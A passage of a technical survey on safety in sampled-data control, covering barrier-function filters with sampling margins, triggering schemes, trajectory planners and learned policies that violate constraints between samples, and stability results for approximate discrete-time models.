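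The paper also adds a relaxation variable ω between 0 and 1. Normally, ψ must keep at least the fraction e^(−λT) of its value until the next sample. The filter may multiply this fraction by ω if it cannot find an input otherwise. At ω = 0, ψ only has to be nonnegative at the next sample. This corresponds to γ = 1, so the guarantee still holds. But the term MT/2 remains, so even the relaxed condition can be impossible to satisfy.

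In the main test, a simulated robot had to drive around an obstacle and reach a target behind it within 5 s, with T = 0.1 s. The paper describes the results for four initial headings, measured from the direction of the obstacle:

| Filter | 0° and 15° | 30° and 90° |
|---|---|---|
| No margin | Enters the obstacle | Avoids the obstacle |
| With margin | Finds no admissible input | Finds no admissible input |
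| With margin and relaxation | Safe, reaches the target | Safe, reaches the target |

The safety condition was too strict at 0° and 15°, and the deadline condition was too strict at 30° and 90°. The relaxed filter also completed a 22-second task with three obstacles and three targets. The paper compares its method only with a filter that has no margin, on the grounds that earlier sampled-data methods cannot handle such constraints. But Oruganti and colleagues' method can handle the position constraint, and the tests do not show how the two methods compare.

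The guarantee depends on M being a true upper bound. To save time, the filter evaluates a bound on |ψ̈| at only a few points, five in these tests. The largest of these values can be too low, so M is only an estimate unless the filter applies the paper's correction, which is based on a Lipschitz constant.

Xiao, Cassandras and Li (2026), in *Robust Taylor-Lagrange Control for Safety-Critical Systems with Guaranteed Feasibility*, do without both α and ψ. If the input controls acceleration, they require

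h(xₖ) + ḣ(xₖ)τ + ½ḧ(xₖ, uₖ)τ² + R(τ) ≥ 0 for every τ from 0 to T.

The first three terms are the Taylor expansion of h, and R(τ) is a lower bound on the remainder. T is the only parameter to tune. The method assumes that h has enough derivatives and that the state and input stay in bounded sets.

In the test, a simulated car starts at 24 m/s, 90 m behind a car travelling at 13.89 m/s, and must keep a gap of at least 10 m. Without R, the method let the gap fall 0.64 m below the limit. With R, the smallest gap exceeded the limit by 6.2 m for T = 0.85 s, by 1.2 m for T = 0.5 s and by 1.25 cm for T = 0.1 s. A carefully tuned barrier filter without a margin also kept the gap above the limit, by less than a thousandth of a millimetre, but it had no guarantee of doing so.

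Some of the extra distance is avoidable because Xiao and colleagues calculate R as if the input could change across its full range during the period, although the controller holds it constant. In the test, this allowance is equivalent to an acceleration of about 3.6 m/s² towards the lead car, whatever the value of T. Despite the paper's title, the feasibility result covers only the effects of sampling and does not address cases where the input limits leave no safe input.

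### Choosing when to update

A fixed sampling period has to be short enough for the most dangerous state, so it wastes updates when the system is far from the boundary. A self-triggered controller calculates at each update how long it can safely hold the new input. An event-triggered controller monitors the system and updates the input when a safety condition is about to fail.

*Self-Triggered Control to Guarantee Forward Pre-Invariance with Uniformly Positive Inter-Event Times* (Kooi, Maghenem and Sanfelice) starts from the rule that the controller can wait h/V seconds if h can fall at a rate of at most V from the current state. This wait shrinks to zero at the boundary, which can force the controller to update arbitrarily often.

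Suppose a vehicle brakes at 5 m/s² from 10 m/s and will stop exactly at a line 10 m away. The rule divides distance by speed, so it schedules the next update after 10/10 = 1 s. By then, the vehicle is 2.5 m from the line and moving at 5 m/s, so the next wait is 0.5 s, and the one after that is 0.25 s. Each wait is half the time left until the vehicle stops, so the rule requires infinitely many updates within two seconds, which no computer can carry out. Control theorists call this Zeno behaviour. A safety proof that proceeds from update to update covers only those two seconds. A triggering scheme therefore needs a minimum time between updates that is greater than zero and achievable by the computer.

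Kooi and colleagues obtain one by using a second rule near the boundary. It applies if the controller makes h rise there at a rate a > 0 when its input is up to date. Suppose this rate decreases by at most b per second while the input is held. Then

h(t) ≥ h(0) + at − bt²/2,

which is nonnegative for at least 2a/b seconds, even if the system starts on the boundary. The controller uses whichever rule gives the longer wait. If 2a/b has a positive lower bound near the boundary and the rest of the safe set is closed and bounded, the waits have a positive minimum. The braking vehicle does not meet the condition, because at the line its distance stops shrinking but does not grow.

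In *Self-triggered Control for Safety Critical Systems Using Control Barrier Functions*, Yang, Belta and Tron calculate how long the barrier condition will stay true under the held input. This safe period is zero when the condition is satisfied with no margin, as often happens with a filter that changes the input as little as possible. Their proof that Zeno behaviour does not occur covers the waiting time that makes the system converge to its goal, but not the safe period.

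In a simulation by Yang and colleagues, a point mass had to stay between −10 and 10 while moving to a target at −7. With updates at a fixed period of 0.75 s, the mass passed the limit at −10, which they attribute to the period being fixed. The self-triggered controller updated more often as the mass approached the limit, and about every 0.32 s near the target. The comparison doesn't show whether a fixed period of 0.32 s would also have been safe.

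Bahati and colleagues' push solves the problem of the zero safe period. It leaves slack in the barrier condition right after each update, and that slack takes at least some minimum time to run out. Their event-triggered controller updates only when no slack is left. Its designer doesn't need to know B, μ or the Lipschitz constants, which are hard to find in practice, but the controller has to monitor the state continuously. A digital monitor also samples the state, so the original problem remains at a faster sampling rate.

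### When the filter has no input left

With a fixed period, the filter needs an admissible input at every sample. Breeden and colleagues give a condition for this that applies to their second-derivative method. Suppose that in every safe state, some admissible input achieves

ḣ ≥ −Γh + m

for fixed positive numbers Γ and m. On the boundary, such an input makes h rise at a rate of at least m. Let M be the largest value of −ḧ over all safe states and admissible inputs. Then the filter can always find an input if

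T ≤ γ/Γ and T ≤ 2m/M.

The first limit ensures that (γ/T)h is at least Γh. The second ensures that the margin, which is at most MT/2, does not exceed m. For the robot in the circle, the assumptions hold with Γ = 1, m = 1, M = 2 and γ = 1, so any period up to 1 s works.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A vehicle standing at the line is safe, but no input immediately increases its distance from the line, so m cannot be positive if h is that distance. The designer can apply the condition to ψ instead. If a vehicle never exceeds 10 m/s and can accelerate or brake at 5 m/s², then with λ = 0.4 per second, full braking raises ψ at a rate of at least 5 − 0.4 × 10 = 1 m/s². The second derivative of ψ has a magnitude of at most 0.4 × 5 = 2 m/s³, so an admissible input exists at every sample for sampling periods up to 1 s.

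The drawback is that ψ ≥ 0 limits the speed to 0.4 times the distance. At 10 m/s, the vehicle has to be 25 m from the line, although it can stop within 10 m. With T = 0.1 s and γ = 1, sampling adds only 25 mm to that distance, because the physical margin in ψ is 0.01 m/s. For this vehicle, the choice of λ rules out far more safe states than the sampling margin does.

A margin that also covers disturbances and measurement errors can take up much more than 25 mm. Oruganti and colleagues simulated 100 runs of a robot passing an obstacle at T = 0.1 s, with position errors of up to 0.5 m in each direction and disturbances of up to 0.3 m/s. The smallest value of h in each run averaged 33.8 m², compared with 1.2 m² for a plain filter without disturbances or errors. Because h is a squared distance minus the square of the required 5 m, these values correspond to clearances of about 2.7 m and 0.1 m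 beyond the required distance, not to the 32.6 m of lost free space reported in the paper. The test does not separate the shares of the margin due to sampling, disturbances and measurement errors.

Breeden and colleagues' limits on the sampling period T also cover only one constraint. When a filter enforces several, there may be no input that satisfies all of them, even if each can be satisfied on its own. A shorter period reduces every margin, but it cannot help if the constraints conflict even without margins.

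## Why do optimizers find the violations between samples?

A trajectory planner plans a vehicle's path in advance by minimising a quantity such as fuel or time under constraints. It usually imposes the constraints only at a limited number of instants, called nodes, so it does not penalise violations between them. If such a violation reduces the quantity being minimised, the optimal plan will include it. An optimised plan can therefore be unsafe between nodes even where a randomly chosen one would probably be safe.

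### How the cheapest plan crosses the line

The cart from the first section has a sampling period of 1 s and a top acceleration of 2 m/s². It is now 0.4 m from the line and moving towards it at 1 m/s. The planner minimises the sum of the squared accelerations, subject to the distance being at least zero at every node. If the cart accelerates away from the line at u for one period, its distance at the next node is 0.4 − 1 + u/2, so u must be at least 1.2 m/s². The plan with the smallest sum uses exactly 1.2 m/s² for that period and then lets the cart coast away.

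To stay behind the line for the whole period, the cart has to stop within 0.4 m, which takes a deceleration of 1/(2 × 0.4) = 1.25 m/s². At 1.2 m/s², it crosses the line after two thirds of a second, goes 17 mm past it, and returns to it exactly at the node.

Every braking command from 1.2 to 2 m/s² passes the check at the nodes. A command picked at random from this range would have a 1 in 16 chance of crossing the line. The planner always picks the command that crosses furthest, because weaker braking gives a lower objective value but is less safe. This choice lowers the objective by only 8%, from 1.56 to 1.44.

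Every plan that is safe at all times also passes the check at the nodes. A planner that checks only the nodes can therefore choose any of those plans, so its minimum objective value cannot be higher than that of a planner that enforces safety at all times. If it is strictly lower, every plan that achieves it must break a constraint between nodes, because all the plans that are safe throughout have higher objective values. This requires no intent from the solver, only that the constraint rules out a plan with a lower objective value. On an empty road, where there is nothing to avoid, both planners would return the same path.

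Random testing is therefore weak evidence about the trajectory an optimizer will return, which may break a limit between nodes even if random trajectories rarely do. Adding nodes makes the possible violations smaller, but the optimal plan may still contain one, and each node adds variables to a problem that a vehicle may have to solve while moving.

### What planners did in simulation

Elango, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-Time Constraint Satisfaction*, compared a node-only planner with one that enforces the constraints throughout. They ran both on the same sparse set of nodes, 10 for the obstacle problem and 5 for the lunar landing:

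| Problem | Limits broken between nodes | Cost, nodes only | Cost, enforced throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle passing ten fixed obstacles | Minimum acceleration | 5.06 | 47.91 |
| Lunar landing of a rocket that can tilt | Thrust and tilt | 170.1 kg | 180.5 kg |
| Mars landing of a point-mass rocket | Minimum thrust and glide slope | 351 kg | 352.4 kg |

In the first problem, the planner minimizes squared acceleration integrated over time, and the magnitude of the acceleration must stay between 0.5 and 6 m/s². The planner sets the acceleration at each node and interpolates linearly in between. Suppose the acceleration is 0.5 m/s² in one direction at one node and 0.5 m/s² in the opposite direction at the next. Both nodes satisfy the limits, but the acceleration passes through zero between them, and the interval adds only a third as much to the objective as a constant 0.5 m/s² would.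 In the node-only solution, the acceleration did fall below the minimum between nodes.

The ninefold difference in cost may overstate the limit's effect. The problem is nonconvex, so the solver guarantees at best a local optimum, and the two plans may be different local optima. The Mars landing is better evidence because it is a convex problem, for which the method converges to the global optimum. The node-only plan saved only 0.4% of the fuel there, but that was enough to make the violating plan optimal. The planner holds the thrust per unit of mass constant over each interval, so the thrust falls as the rocket burns fuel and can drop below the engine's minimum before the next node.

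Elango and colleagues also let the ten obstacles swing back and forth. With the same number of nodes, the node-only planner then produced no physically meaningful plan because of aliasing in the obstacles' motion.

Optimizers can also plan paths through fixed obstacles. In *A Differentiable Signed Distance Representation for Continuous Collision Avoidance*, Guthrie (2022) planned a 100 m drive for a simulated car in 13 steps over 10 s, minimizing control effort. When the plan avoided collisions only at the sampled times, it took the car straight through a thin wall. The car is 5 m long and moves 7.7 m per step on average, which leaves a gap of about 2.7 m between successive positions, enough to fit a thin wall. Game programmers call this tunnelling, because a fast bullet can pass through a wall between two frames in the same way. According to Guthrie, it can happen even if the solver starts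 from a path that goes around the wall.

When Guthrie replaced the wall with an obstacle too wide to cross in one step, the planner steered around it but cut the corner. Engineers often respond by enlarging the obstacles and limiting the vehicle's speed. This can close off narrow passages the vehicle could safely use, and it usually requires shorter steps.

Optimizers can violate limits on orientation as well as position. Kim, Kamath and colleagues (2024), in *Six-Degree-of-Freedom Aircraft Landing Trajectory Planning with Runway Alignment*, planned the approach of a simulated 120-tonne aircraft whose roll angle had to stay within 15°. The aircraft started about 64 km from the runway with a roll of −14°. In the plan with node-only constraints, the roll exceeded 30° during the first interval, although it was within the limit at every node. The study doesn't give the objective values of the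 two plans, so it doesn't show that the violation improved the objective. But the objective penalised angular velocity only at the nodes, so rolling quickly between them carried no direct penalty.

*Sampled-data optimal control of linear fractional-order systems* (Sopasakis, 2026) gives an example. In a fractional-order system, the future depends on the whole past trajectory, not only on the present state. The test plant has two variables, and the first must stay between −0.55 and 0.55. The controller updates its input every 0.2 time units. From the initial state (−0.45947, −1.46975), a plan exists that is safe at all times. When the constraints applied only at the samples, the planned trajectory's first variable reached −0.55486 after about 0.059 time units, 0.9% beyond the limit. Because the problem is convex and a safe plan was available, the optimisation selected this violation.

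Sopasakis reports a larger violation, −0.628, from the start (−0.55, −1.125), but it is weaker evidence about optimisers because, as with the cart in the first section, no input could have prevented it. The first variable starts at its limit and is heading outwards, and the input cannot affect it quickly enough to keep it inside.

### Adding up the violation

Elango and colleagues remove the free violations by making the planner keep a running total of them. In terms of the safety function h, the method works as follows:

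1. Measure the violation at each instant by max(0, −h)², which is zero in a safe state and positive in an unsafe one.
2. Add a variable y to the plant's state, with ẏ = max(0, −h(x))².
3. Integrate the enlarged system from each node to the next.
4. Require y to end each interval at the value with which it began.

Since ẏ is never negative, y can only rise or stay the same. If y ends an interval where it began, it never rose in between, so the violation was zero at almost all times. Any exceptions take up no time, such as the single instant at which an input jumps. If h is continuous and depends only on the state, no exceptions occur inside the interval, because any violation would last for a while and raise y. Conversely, a plan that is safe throughout never raises y. One equation per interval therefore replaces infinitely many inequalities. Control theorists have used versions of this idea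 since the 1960s.

The equivalence holds for the exact integral, but a computer approximates that integral by evaluating h at finitely many points within the interval, so it could still miss a violation that fits between them. The integration steps have to be short enough for the plant's dynamics.

The equation also breaks a requirement of the theory behind the solver, that the gradients of the constraints be linearly independent. When a plan satisfies the equation, the violation is zero throughout, and so is the derivative of its square. A small change in the plan then has no first-order effect on y, so the gradient of the new constraint coincides with that of the equation that defines y.

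Penalties do not work well with the exact equation either. The solver replaces difficult constraints with penalty terms in the cost function. Suppose a violation of size v lowers the rest of the cost by sv and adds a penalty of γv². The total is lowest at v = s/(2γ), which is positive for every finite weight γ, because the reduction exceeds the penalty whenever the violation is small enough. The solver therefore still chooses to violate the constraint, but by a smaller amount.

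Elango and colleagues therefore let y rise by up to a small tolerance ε in each interval. This permits some violation, and they bound its size. If h changes by at most ω per second, a violation that reaches size v has to build up or die away gradually, and it raises y by at least v³/(4ω). For small enough ε, it follows that

v ≤ (4εω)^(1/3).

With ε = 10⁻⁴ and ω = 1, the bound is 0.074. The bound is proportional to the cube root of the tolerance ε, so making it ten times smaller requires a tolerance a thousand times smaller. The actual violations can be well below the bound. In the obstacle tests, a tolerance near 10⁻⁴ kept them within 1%.

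If even a bounded violation is unacceptable, the designer can tighten the constraint by the amount of the bound. A plan that meets the relaxed condition for the tightened constraint then satisfies the original constraint at every instant. Like the margins for sampled safety filters, this margin depends on a constant, ω, that may be hard to estimate. If the estimate of ω is too cautious, the designer can instead solve the problem repeatedly with smaller tolerances, starting each time from the previous plan, until the violations are acceptable.

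The method is fast enough for onboard planning. It took an average of 59 ms for the obstacle problem and 43 ms for the lunar landing over 1,000 runs. Kim and colleagues used the same integral for the aircraft's roll and pitch, and both then stayed within their limits for the whole flight.

### Constraining the whole segment

To prevent collisions between two nodes, a planner can constrain the region the vehicle passes through. Guthrie takes the smallest convex region that contains the car's outline at both nodes and widens it by a distance r to allow for the curve of the path. The planner then searches for a straight line that separates this region from the obstacle. If it finds one, the car cannot touch the obstacle during the step. With this constraint, the simulated car drove around the wall and the corner.

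The guarantee depends on r being large enough for every manoeuvre. Guthrie simulated many manoeuvres, computed the r that each one needed and fitted a polynomial in speed and steering angle to the results. The fitted r could be too small for a manoeuvre between the simulated ones, so it needs a separate check. In sharp turns, the widened region is also considerably larger than the space the car uses.

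If the vehicle moves in a straight line between nodes, r can be zero. Caregnato-Neto and Ferreira (2025), in *Improved Corner Cutting Constraints for Mixed-Integer Motion Planning*, apply this to a small vehicle that turns only at the nodes. Their planner is a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here those variables are zero or one, so they can represent choices. Each side of a convex, polygonal obstacle lies on an infinite line, and a point is outside the obstacle if it is beyond at least one of these lines. The planner chooses such a line for each node. A planner that constrains only the nodes may choose different lines for two successive nodes, and the path between them can then cut through a corner of the obstacle.

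An older constraint requires both nodes to be beyond the same line. The segment between them is then beyond that line too, so it misses the obstacle. But to get around a corner, the path needs a node in the area beyond both lines, which can add a step.

Caregnato-Neto and Ferreira only require some point z on the segment to be beyond both lines. The part from the first node to z has both ends beyond the first line, so the whole part is too. The part from z to the second node is beyond the second line for the same reason. Neither part touches the obstacle, so the vehicle can round the corner without a node there. The vehicle's speed is never negative, so it cannot overshoot the end of a segment and come back, as the cart did.

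They tested the constraints in 400 random scenarios, with a cost that combined travel time and acceleration:

| Constraint | Mean cost | Mean solution time | Longest solution time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both nodes beyond the same line | 5.32 | 2.61 s | 32.4 s |
| One of five fixed points beyond both lines | 4.59 | 14.77 s | 482.6 s |
| Any point beyond both lines | 4.44 | 18.94 s | 276.5 s |

The new constraint lowers the mean cost by 17%, but the problem takes about seven times as long to solve. Caregnato-Neto and Ferreira consider it suitable for planning a route in advance but too slow for a vehicle that has to replan as it drives.

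Sopasakis encloses the whole response of the plant instead of a path in space. If a curve's second derivative is at most L over an interval of length one, and the curve is evaluated at q + 1 equally spaced points, the whole curve lies within L/(8q) of the smallest convex set that contains those points. If that set, enlarged by L/(8q), satisfies the constraint, so does the curve. The T²/8 rule gives a smaller distance, L/(8q²).

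In a fractional-order plant, however, the response to a new input can start with an infinite rate of change, so no finite L exists. Sopasakis treats that part of the response separately and makes it smooth by rescaling time. Dividing each sampling period into shorter intervals tightens the enclosure. With 16 intervals per period, the planner planned 20 periods ahead in less than 60 ms.

### Requirements such as "eventually" and "until"

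The constraints so far must hold at all times. Signal temporal logic, a formal language, can also express requirements such as "eventually reach the charging station" or "stay in the corridor until the door is open". *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic* (Uzun and Açıkmeşe, 2026) points out that checking only at the nodes can accept a trajectory that violates an "always" requirement between nodes, and reject one that meets an "eventually" requirement only between nodes.

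For "always" requirements, the checks accept some plans that violate the requirement between nodes, as in all the examples above. For "eventually" requirements, they reject some plans that meet the requirement. A vehicle that passes through the charging station between two nodes has met the requirement, but the planner doesn't count the visit. The planner then has to bring the vehicle there at a node, which can make the plan less efficient. An "until" requirement contains both kinds of condition, so the checks can make either error.

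Uzun and Açıkmeşe extend the extra state to these requirements. They add states that accumulate a measure of how well the trajectory meets each part of the formula over its time interval, and they combine the results into one constraint with a smooth function. A parameter controls how closely this constraint matches the exact requirement. They also describe an alternative that evaluates the formula at every point of the numerical integration. This avoids approximating the formula, but it is only as accurate as the integration and requires more bookkeeping. They demonstrate the approach on a point mass and a simulated quadrotor.

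### Policies trained by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program uses trial and error to find a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that maximizes reward. Designers often discourage unsafe behaviour by subtracting a penalty whenever a step ends in an unsafe state. If the reward depends only on the states and actions at each step, violations between steps are not penalized, just as they are not for a node-only planner. A policy that saves time or energy through such violations then receives more reward than one that avoids them.

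This is an untested prediction from the argument, because none of the experiments in this section trained a policy. The violations by Guo and colleagues' trained robots do not test the prediction, because a separate controller corrected the robots' actions.

The effect is probably weaker in a trained policy than in a planner, because policies usually act with some randomness during training. The optimised cart above returns to the line exactly at the node, so random errors in its motion would often leave it on the wrong side and incur the penalty. Training therefore favours some clearance at the steps, though not necessarily enough. By the T²/8 rule, the cart would need 0.25 m of clearance at both ends of a period to rule out every crossing.

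To avoid the penalty reliably, a policy would also have to learn to time its approach. Guthrie's car moves 7.7 m per step, and if it drove through the thin wall at a random point in that cycle, it would overlap the wall at one of the steps about 65% of the time. If the simulator models collisions with short enough steps, the wall stops the car, whereas a limit on roll or speed, or a line on the floor, is not a physical barrier.

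Unlike a planner's strict constraint, the penalty is finite, so a policy may commit violations even at the time steps if they bring in more reward than the penalty takes away.

If the simulator computes several small steps for each action, the designer can penalize the largest violation among them, or accumulate the violation as Elango and colleagues do. A squared penalty would still leave small violations worthwhile, for the reason given above. A penalty proportional to the violation can eliminate them if its weight is large enough.

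A direct test would be to train the same policy twice, once with penalties per action and once with penalties per small step, and count each version's violations between actions. A policy that acts at random would provide a baseline. If the version penalized per action violated the constraint more often than both the other version and the baseline, that would suggest that training had favoured the violations and that coarse sampling alone did not explain them.

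## What if the discrete-time model is only an approximation?

Designers of nonlinear systems mostly work with an approximate discrete-time model, whose error shrinks as the sampling period gets shorter. A controller that works on the model can fail on the plant however short the sampling period, even for the cart. Control theorists have found conditions under which such a controller will also work on the plant if it samples fast enough, but most of their results concern stability, meaning that the state settles at a rest point. A stable system can still break a safety limit before it settles.

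### Why the exact model is usually missing

Obtaining the exact model requires solving ẋ = f(x, u) over a whole period for every starting state and every held input. The matrix exponential does this for linear plants. But even for an inverted pendulum, no formula in elementary functions gives the angle at the next sample. In suitable units, its equation of motion is θ̈ = sin θ + u, where θ is the angle from upright and u is the torque.

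Nešić and Postoyan describe two further obstacles in *Nonlinear Sampled-Data Systems*. First, the next state may not exist. Take the plant ẋ = x³ + u with u held at zero. From x = 5 the solution is 5/√(1 − 50t), which becomes infinite after 0.02 s, so for T = 0.1 s there is no next sample to predict. Second, an input that enters the plant linearly generally enters the exact discrete-time model nonlinearly, and a safety filter that uses this model to predict h is then no longer a quadratic program. Lifting, which keeps the behavior over the whole sampling period for linear plants, also seems less useful for nonlinear ones because the computations become too heavy.

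The simplest substitute is the Euler model,

F(x, u) = x + T f(x, u),

which treats the speed at the sample as constant for the whole period. The midpoint rule first estimates the state halfway through the period and uses the speed there:

F(x, u) = x + T f( x + (T/2) f(x, u), u ).

Both belong to the Runge-Kutta family, whose members combine the values of f at one or more points.

Suppose the pendulum starts at rest at 0.5 rad, with no torque and T = 0.1 s. The Euler model predicts that it will still be at 0.5 rad at the next sample, but the true angle is 0.5024 rad. The midpoint rule gets both the angle and the angular speed right to within 0.0001. Halving T cuts the per-step error to about a quarter for Euler and about an eighth for midpoint. It also doubles the number of steps per second, but the total error still falls.

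### A controller that fast sampling cannot rescue

That reasoning assumes that the input stays the same when T changes. Nešić and Teel, in *Sampled-data control of nonlinear systems*, give an example where it does not. The plant is the cart, with position p and velocity v, and the controller is

u = −(p + 2v)/T.

The Euler model of the cart leaves out the term (T²/2)u, as the simplified model in the first section did. With this controller it becomes

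pₖ₊₁ = pₖ + T vₖ

vₖ₊₁ = −pₖ − vₖ.

Applying these two lines twice multiplies the state by 1 − T, so the eigenvalues are ±√(1 − T). For T = 0.1 s, the predicted state shrinks by 10% every two steps. When T is small, it decays roughly as e^(−t/2).

Putting the missing term back changes only the first line. The term equals −(T/2)(pₖ + 2vₖ), so its velocity part cancels T vₖ exactly:

pₖ₊₁ = (1 − T/2) pₖ

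vₖ₊₁ = −pₖ − vₖ.

The eigenvalues are now 1 − T/2 and −1. The second does not depend on T, and a component that belongs to it never decays. If the cart starts at position 0 with a speed of 1 m/s and T = 0.1 s, the two models give:

| Time (s) | Position, Euler (m) | Velocity, Euler (m/s) | True position (m) | True velocity (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
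| 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.9 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 1 |

The command alternates between −20 and +20 m/s², and between samples the cart swings out to 0.025 m on one side, then the other, indefinitely. This is the alternating pattern from the second section, which does not appear in the position readings.

Shrinking T does not help because the controller's gain grows as 1/T. From this start, the magnitude of the command is 2/T and that of the swing is T/4. At T = 0.01 s the swing is only 2.5 mm, but the command is 200 m/s² and the cart still reverses between +1 and −1 m/s at every sample. The cart might still stay within a position limit, but it would violate a speed limit, and an actual motor would not withstand the reversals. The one-step error is (T/2)|p + 2v|, which is proportional to T instead of T². Since there are 1/T steps per second, the error made per second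 is the same at any sampling rate.

The failure can be worse, as another of Nešić and Teel's examples shows. The input sets the rate of change of the acceleration, and the controller is designed to bring the Euler model to rest in three steps. With this controller, the exact model has an eigenvalue of about −2.644 for every sampling period T, so part of the state grows in magnitude by a factor of about 2.644 at each step, and by almost 17,000 over ten steps. Faster sampling makes the state grow more quickly because the steps are shorter.

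A designer can often detect such faults by refining the model while keeping the controller fixed. If the cart's model takes ten Euler steps of 0.01 s within each period of 0.1 s, its eigenvalues are 0.950 and −0.995 instead of ±0.949. With a hundred steps, the second eigenvalue is −0.9995. An eigenvalue that moves towards −1 as the model improves is a clear warning. *A framework for stabilization of nonlinear sampled-data systems* (Nešić and Teel, 2004) covers designs in which the sampling period stays fixed and only the integration step shrinks.

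### When an approximate model is good enough

*Sufficient conditions for stabilization of sampled-data nonlinear systems via discrete-time approximations* (Nešić, Teel and Kokotović, 1999) considers a family of controllers, one for each sampling period. Nešić and Teel's survey states the conditions in two parts.

The first part concerns the model. Write Fᵉ for the exact model, Fᵃ for the approximate one and u_T for the controller designed for period T. The approximate model is one-step consistent if, for every bounded region of states,

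‖Fᵉ(x, u_T(x)) − Fᵃ(x, u_T(x))‖ ≤ T ρ(T)

for all states x in the region and all small enough T, where ρ(T) goes to zero with T. The error in one step must therefore shrink faster than the step itself. One can check this without knowing Fᵉ. For the Euler model it is enough that, for states in a bounded region, f(y, u_T(x)) stays below a bound that does not depend on T, and changes continuously with y in a way that does not depend on T either. The cart's controller violates the first requirement, since its command grows as 1/T.

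The second part concerns stability, which must be uniform in T. There has to be a Lyapunov function V_T for each period, a measure of how far the state is from rest that decreases at every step of the approximate model. Three things must not depend on T:

- V_T(x) lies between two fixed increasing functions of ‖x‖.
- In one step of the approximate model, V_T falls by at least T α₃(‖x‖), where α₃ is zero at rest and increases with distance from it.
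- V_T changes by at most M per unit of distance between states, in any bounded region away from the rest point.

In one step of the true plant, V_T then changes by at most

−T α₃(‖x‖) + M T ρ(T).

This is negative as long as α₃(‖x‖) exceeds Mρ(T). The state therefore keeps approaching the rest point until it is so close that the model's error matters as much as the controller's correction. Shrinking T shrinks that neighbourhood. The resulting property is called practical stability: for every R > 0, however small, all sufficiently short periods give

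‖x(kT)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0)‖, kT) + R,

where β decays to zero as time passes. The result is also semiglobal, which means that starting further from rest may require a shorter period.

The cart's Euler model is stable uniformly in T, so that example fails only the consistency condition. The three-step controller also fails the uniformity condition. If the position starts at 1 m with T = 0.1 s, its Euler model reaches an acceleration of −100 m/s² before coming to rest, and this peak grows as 1/T².

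A high gain is not always harmful. For the plant ẋ = x + u, Nešić and Teel take u = −(1/T + 1)x. The Euler model predicts that the state will be zero after one step, but at T = 0.1 s it is about −0.05 times its previous value. This error is proportional to T, so the model is not one-step consistent, yet the plant settles quickly because every step removes most of the error from the step before. Nešić and Teel have a second theorem for such cases, which bounds the error accumulated over a fixed length of time. Neither this bound nor one-step consistency implies the other.

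### Results stronger than practical stability

Practical stability allows the plant to hover within a distance R of the rest point without ever settling. Vallarella, Cardone and Haimovich (2021), in *Semiglobal exponential input-to-state stability of sampled-data systems*, remove this remainder by requiring the model's error to vanish as the state approaches rest. Without disturbances, their condition on the two closed-loop models is

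‖Fᵃ(x) − Fᵉ(y)‖ ≤ (1 + KT)‖x − y‖ + T ρ(T) max(‖x‖, ‖y‖).

Under this condition, if the approximate model converges exponentially, the exact model does too, even when the sampling period T varies. Every explicit Runge-Kutta model satisfies the condition if the controller stays bounded as T shrinks, the plant stays at rest when it starts at rest, and, in each bounded region, the closed-loop speed f(x, u_T(x)) has a Lipschitz constant that does not grow as T shrinks.

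The guarantee is still semiglobal, and this limit matters for the paper's plant, ẋ = x³ + u. The controller depends on T and imitates the stable system ẋ = −x³ − 2x. At T = 0.1 s, the calculated response converges from x = 3, but from x = 5 the held input has the wrong sign and the state becomes infinite in less than 0.02 s.

Vallarella and Haimovich (2022), in *On the stability of nonlinear sampled-data systems and their continuous-time limits*, do without the approximate model. They take the controller's limit as T goes to zero and ask whether it stabilises the plant in continuous time. Under their conditions, the continuous-time loop is exponentially stable near the rest point if and only if the exact discrete-time model is, for all sufficiently short periods. Similar equivalences hold for stability from larger sets of starting states. The plant and the limiting controller must be locally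 Lipschitz, and the controllers must have Lipschitz constants that do not grow as T shrinks. They must also approach their limit in the sense that

‖u_T(x) − u₀(x)‖ ≤ ρ(T)‖x‖.

A correction of √T x is acceptable, but the cart's controller has no limit at all.

These theorems require a "sufficiently short" sampling period, which is a weakness for anyone whose computer limits the sampling rate. The plant ẋ = u with u = −2x converges for sampling periods below 1 s and diverges for longer ones, but the equivalence alone does not give this threshold. Nešić and Loría warn in *On uniform asymptotic stability of time-varying parameterized discrete-time cascades* that controllers designed in continuous time may need faster sampling than the hardware allows.

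### From stable samples to a stable system

All these results describe the state at the samples. Nešić, Teel and Sontag (1999), in *Formulas relating KL stability estimates of discrete-time and sampled-data nonlinear systems*, extend stability to the time in between. Suppose the exact discrete-time model is stable, with ‖x(kT)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0)‖, kT), and that growth within a period is limited by

‖x(kT + s)‖ ≤ γ(‖x(kT)‖) for 0 ≤ s ≤ T,

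where γ is continuous and increasing with γ(0) = 0. Substituting the first bound into the second gives

‖x(kT + s)‖ ≤ γ( β(‖x(0)‖, kT) ),

which still decays to zero. The sampled-data system is therefore stable at all times.

For stability, it makes no difference whether γ multiplies the state by 1.1 or by 100, because either way the product goes to zero. For safety, that factor can decide whether the system hits something. Consider another controller for the cart, this time designed on the exact model:

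u = −p/T² − 3v/(2T).

The controller brings the cart to rest in two steps. If the cart starts at position 0 with a velocity of 1 m/s and T = 0.1 s, its sampled positions are 0, 25 mm and 0, and it then stays at 0. Between the first two samples, its position is t − 7.5t² metres, which peaks at 33 mm. If the limit is 30 mm, the cart exceeds it even though the system satisfies the theorem.

Vallarella, Cardone and Haimovich do limit the excursion between samples, by adding the speed-limit bound from the third section to the bound at the last sample. They have a neater argument for controllers that don't depend on the sampling period. If their bound holds at the samples for every sequence of periods shorter than some T*, it holds at all times, because any moment between two samples could have been the next sample.

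They use this argument only for stability, but it works for safety too. If a controller's input depends on the state alone, and h is at least zero at the samples for every sequence of periods up to T*, then h is at least zero at every instant. A proof for one fixed period isn't enough. In the first section, for example, a reading after half a second would have shown the cart past its line.

### Practical safety

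Taylor and colleagues carried the framework of approximate models over to barrier functions. Their filter predicts the next state with an approximate model F and requires

h(F(x, u)) ≥ h(x) − T α(h(x)),

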